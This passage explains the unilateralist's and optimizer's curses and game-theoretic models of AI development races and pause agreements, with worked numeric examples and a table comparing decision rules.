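Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this causes trouble even if all the parties want what is best for everyone. Each party estimates the value of a project, and its estimate equals the true value V plus a random error. It goes ahead if the estimate is positive. With N parties whose errors are independent, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

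1 − F(−V)ᴺ

where F(x) is the probability that an error is below x.

Suppose there are ten parties and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100. In the running example, an error of 100 corresponds to misjudging the risk by ten percentage points. If the true value is −10, each party has a 46% chance of getting a positive estimate, and the chance that at least one acts is 99.8%. If the true value is −200, each party has only a 2% chance of getting a positive estimate, but the chance that at least one acts is still 21%.

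A decision to hold back is therefore hardest to maintain when a project's expected value is just below zero, but launching such a project does little harm on average. The expected harm is greatest for projects with an expected value of about −115. If ten parties could each decide to launch such a project, at least one of them would do so 74% of the time, for an expected loss of 85, compared with 14 if a single party decided.

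In 1859, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner who thought a few would do little harm, imported a dozen or two, and their descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

The figures for ten parties assume that their mistakes are independent. If they all relied on the same flawed evidence, they would behave like one party, and the chance of launching a project worth −10 would fall to 46%. AI companies read much of the same research, so their situation is probably between these two cases.

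### The optimizer's curse

A single party choosing among several options has a similar problem. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the option with the highest estimate is overrated on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth zero and the errors again have a standard deviation of 100. The highest of the three estimates averages +85, so anyone who believes it should expect to be disappointed by 85. If the true values are 100 apart, the average disappointment is still 54, a figure that Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected from the original paper's 22. A developer who picks the best-looking of several designs should expect this kind of disappointment. When ten parties judge one project, the highest estimate is too high by 154 on average.

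Smith and Winkler propose correcting each estimate by combining it with what was plausible beforehand. If the true values of such projects are spread around zero as widely as the errors, an estimate of +150 should be halved to +75.

That correction leaves an expected value of +75, which still favors launching. When others could also launch, the party also has to consider why none of them has. If nine equally well-informed parties would each have launched with an estimate above 150, and none did, that is evidence against the project, and it lowers the expected value from +75 to about zero. With ten parties, each should therefore launch only if its estimate exceeds about 150. On the same assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues find thresholds of 54 for two parties and 100 for four.

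The post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse doesn't affect everyone who acts alone. Parties who adjust for the curse do avoid most of it, but they need to know roughly how many others could act, how good the others' information is and whether the others use the same rule.

### What the remedies cost

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which each party becomes less willing to act alone until the group as a whole no longer acts too often. The parties could share their evidence, raise their thresholds for acting, accept a majority vote, or let the tallest person decide, since height has nothing to do with optimism. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its dangers, and the Asilomar conference produced guidelines the following year.

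The table shows the chance that a project goes ahead under different rules, with the same errors as before.

| True value | One party decides | Any of ten acts on a positive estimate | Any of ten acts above 150 | At least six of ten must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −200 | 2% | 21% | 0.2% | Less than 0.1% |
| −100 | 16% | 82% | 6% | 0.2% |
| −10 | 46% | 99.8% | 43% | 28% |
| +10 | 54% | Over 99.9% | 57% | 48% |
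| +50 | 69% | Over 99.9% | 82% | 83% |

These rules also block good projects. A vote stops about one in six projects worth +50, and nearly all of those would go ahead if anyone could act alone. Giving every party a veto is worse, because the most pessimistic party then decides. A project worth +10 would have a 99.8% chance of being blocked.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history might not have gone better if everyone had conformed. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against their principle. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. The historical record is also weak evidence about technologies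 that could cause extinction, because nobody would be left to record such a failure.

### Private and social break-even risk

Real developers also have interests of their own. Suppose a developer receives a share a of the gain and bears a share b of the loss. Launching benefits the developer if (1 − p)aG is greater than pbL, which means that

p < aG/(aG + bL)

Society's break-even risk is G/(G + L), so the developer's is higher whenever its share of the gain, a, is greater than its share of the loss, b. In the running example, a developer who receives 20% of the gain and bears 2% of the loss has a break-even risk of 20/(20 + 18), or 53%, compared with 10% for society. At a 30% risk, a launch has an expected value of +8.6 for the developer and −200 for society.

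Extinction would kill the developer's owners too, but their lives are a tiny part of the total loss. Fines and compulsory insurance can raise b for smaller disasters but not for extinction, because nobody would be left to collect. Any rule against that risk therefore has to apply before the launch.

If b is greater than a, the developer is too cautious. This could happen with a medicine that mostly benefits people who don't pay for it, if its maker is liable for any harm.

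### Going first as the lesser evil

Suppose company A could launch at a 12% risk and its rival B at a 15% risk, and the first launch determines the outcome. In the running example, a launch by A is worth −20, a launch by B is worth −50, and no launch is worth 0. A would prefer that nobody launched. But if A is sure that B will launch otherwise, A's choice is between −20 and −50, and launching first seems better. B may reason the same way if it believes its own system is safer.

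The argument depends on the assumption that B will launch anyway. If B launches with probability q when A holds back, holding back is worth −50q, so going first is better only if q is above 40%. That probability depends partly on what B expects A to do, so each company's fear that the other will launch can cause the race.

A must also be right that its own system is safer. If A's risk is also 15%, going first is never better than holding back. The three-point advantage is A's own estimate, and hurrying could easily eliminate it. A rushed launch by A with a 16% risk would be worth −60, worse than letting B go first.

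*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for this, but its main findings came from exploratory analyses, and the experiment covered only private risk, not risk to everyone.

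If being first brings A a private prize worth 30, launching is worth +10 to A, which is better than the 0 from mutual restraint. A would then launch even if it were certain that B would not, so reassurance about B would no longer be enough. An agreement would also have to punish a launch or share out the prize.

### How rivals cut safety

The risks in the example were fixed, but in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team chooses its own safety level s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins, where c is its capability. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, the losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams, so at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

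Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the best is ahead of the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Winning that way would be worth slightly less than s − Δ to the second team, whereas letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e (or 1, if Δ is greater than e).

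If teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two teams are on average a third apart, so at an enmity of e = 1 the risk of disaster is 67%. With five teams, the best two are on average only a sixth apart, and the risk is 83%. Halving the enmity between two teams lowers the risk from 67% to 42%. *Racing to the precipice* also finds that the danger rises when teams know more about each other, because a leader who sees a close rival cuts back on safety. But the model leaves out the possibility that nobody builds the AI.

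*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons why competing laboratories move too fast: each wants to win the prize, and each ignores the danger to the others. In the paper's model, three laboratories race through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule limited all three to the pace that was best for them jointly, the period would last 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4%. Averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed, the contest for the prize explains 65% of the difference in risk, and ignoring the danger to others explains the rest.

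These numbers are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a published scenario, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the laboratories race at that speed. The risk under a common rule is low only if safety knowledge accumulates quickly and the danger ends when the period does. More generally, one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partway.

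### When an agreement holds

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Amodei called in September for slowing the development of the most advanced AI, and that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk voiced support.

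In the example with A and B, if A's only motive is to prevent something worse, an agreement can work without making cheating impossible, as long as it brings the probability that B launches below 40%. Inspections might lower it that far even if a promise doesn't.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, calculate when two states would keep an agreement to limit AI. They propose devices built into AI chips that could prove how the chips had been used. If keeping the agreement is worth 1, and both losing the race and a catastrophe are worth 0, neither state gains by cheating as long as

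value of winning × (1 − risk of catastrophe in a race) × cheater's chance of winning < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk is 10%, the agreement is stable unless the cheater's chance of winning exceeds 74%. Quick detection keeps that chance closer to 50%, because the other state can respond before it falls far behind. If winning is worth 2, the limit drops to 56%, so even a modest head start could make cheating worthwhile. (Aarne and Petrie also say that no head start justifies cheating once the risk exceeds 1 divided by the value of winning. Their own condition gives 1 minus that number, or 33% instead of 67% when winning is worth 1.5.)

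States would probably rather lose to a rival than be destroyed. If losing is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the 74% limit falls to 61%. The agreement is less stable because cheating and losing is less bad.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* examines when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. In its model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, and a disaster becomes possible only when the leading company gets ahead of it. If the danger is low, the companies race. If the danger is high, it is no longer stable for both to race regardless of what the other does, but it is stable for both to slow down. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible. In one example, each company gets 0.40 per unit of its initial profit if both start level and keep pace with safety research, and 0.345 if both race. But a company with a slight lead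 gets only 0.340 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, so it has no reason to slow down alone.

In this in-between range, hidden progress can destroy the agreement, because a company that cheats can build a lead before its rival finds out. More information therefore helps, whereas it increased the danger in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, where teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to what the others do. In Gan's model, each company can slow down because it knows that its rival would see it cheat and start racing. Safety audits alone don't provide that assurance. Gan points out that the voluntary White House accord signed by six companies in September 2026 requires them but sets no limit on speed, so in his model it doesn't slow the race.

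Trust matters as well as monitoring. In *Racing to Ruin*, each company may suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever the danger. If trust is low enough, both keep going until disaster strikes. If trust is moderate, they may stop immediately or race to disaster. Faster monitoring can at first make things worse, because a company that will soon know whether its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for the rival to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping immediately becomes stable again only when monitoring is even faster.
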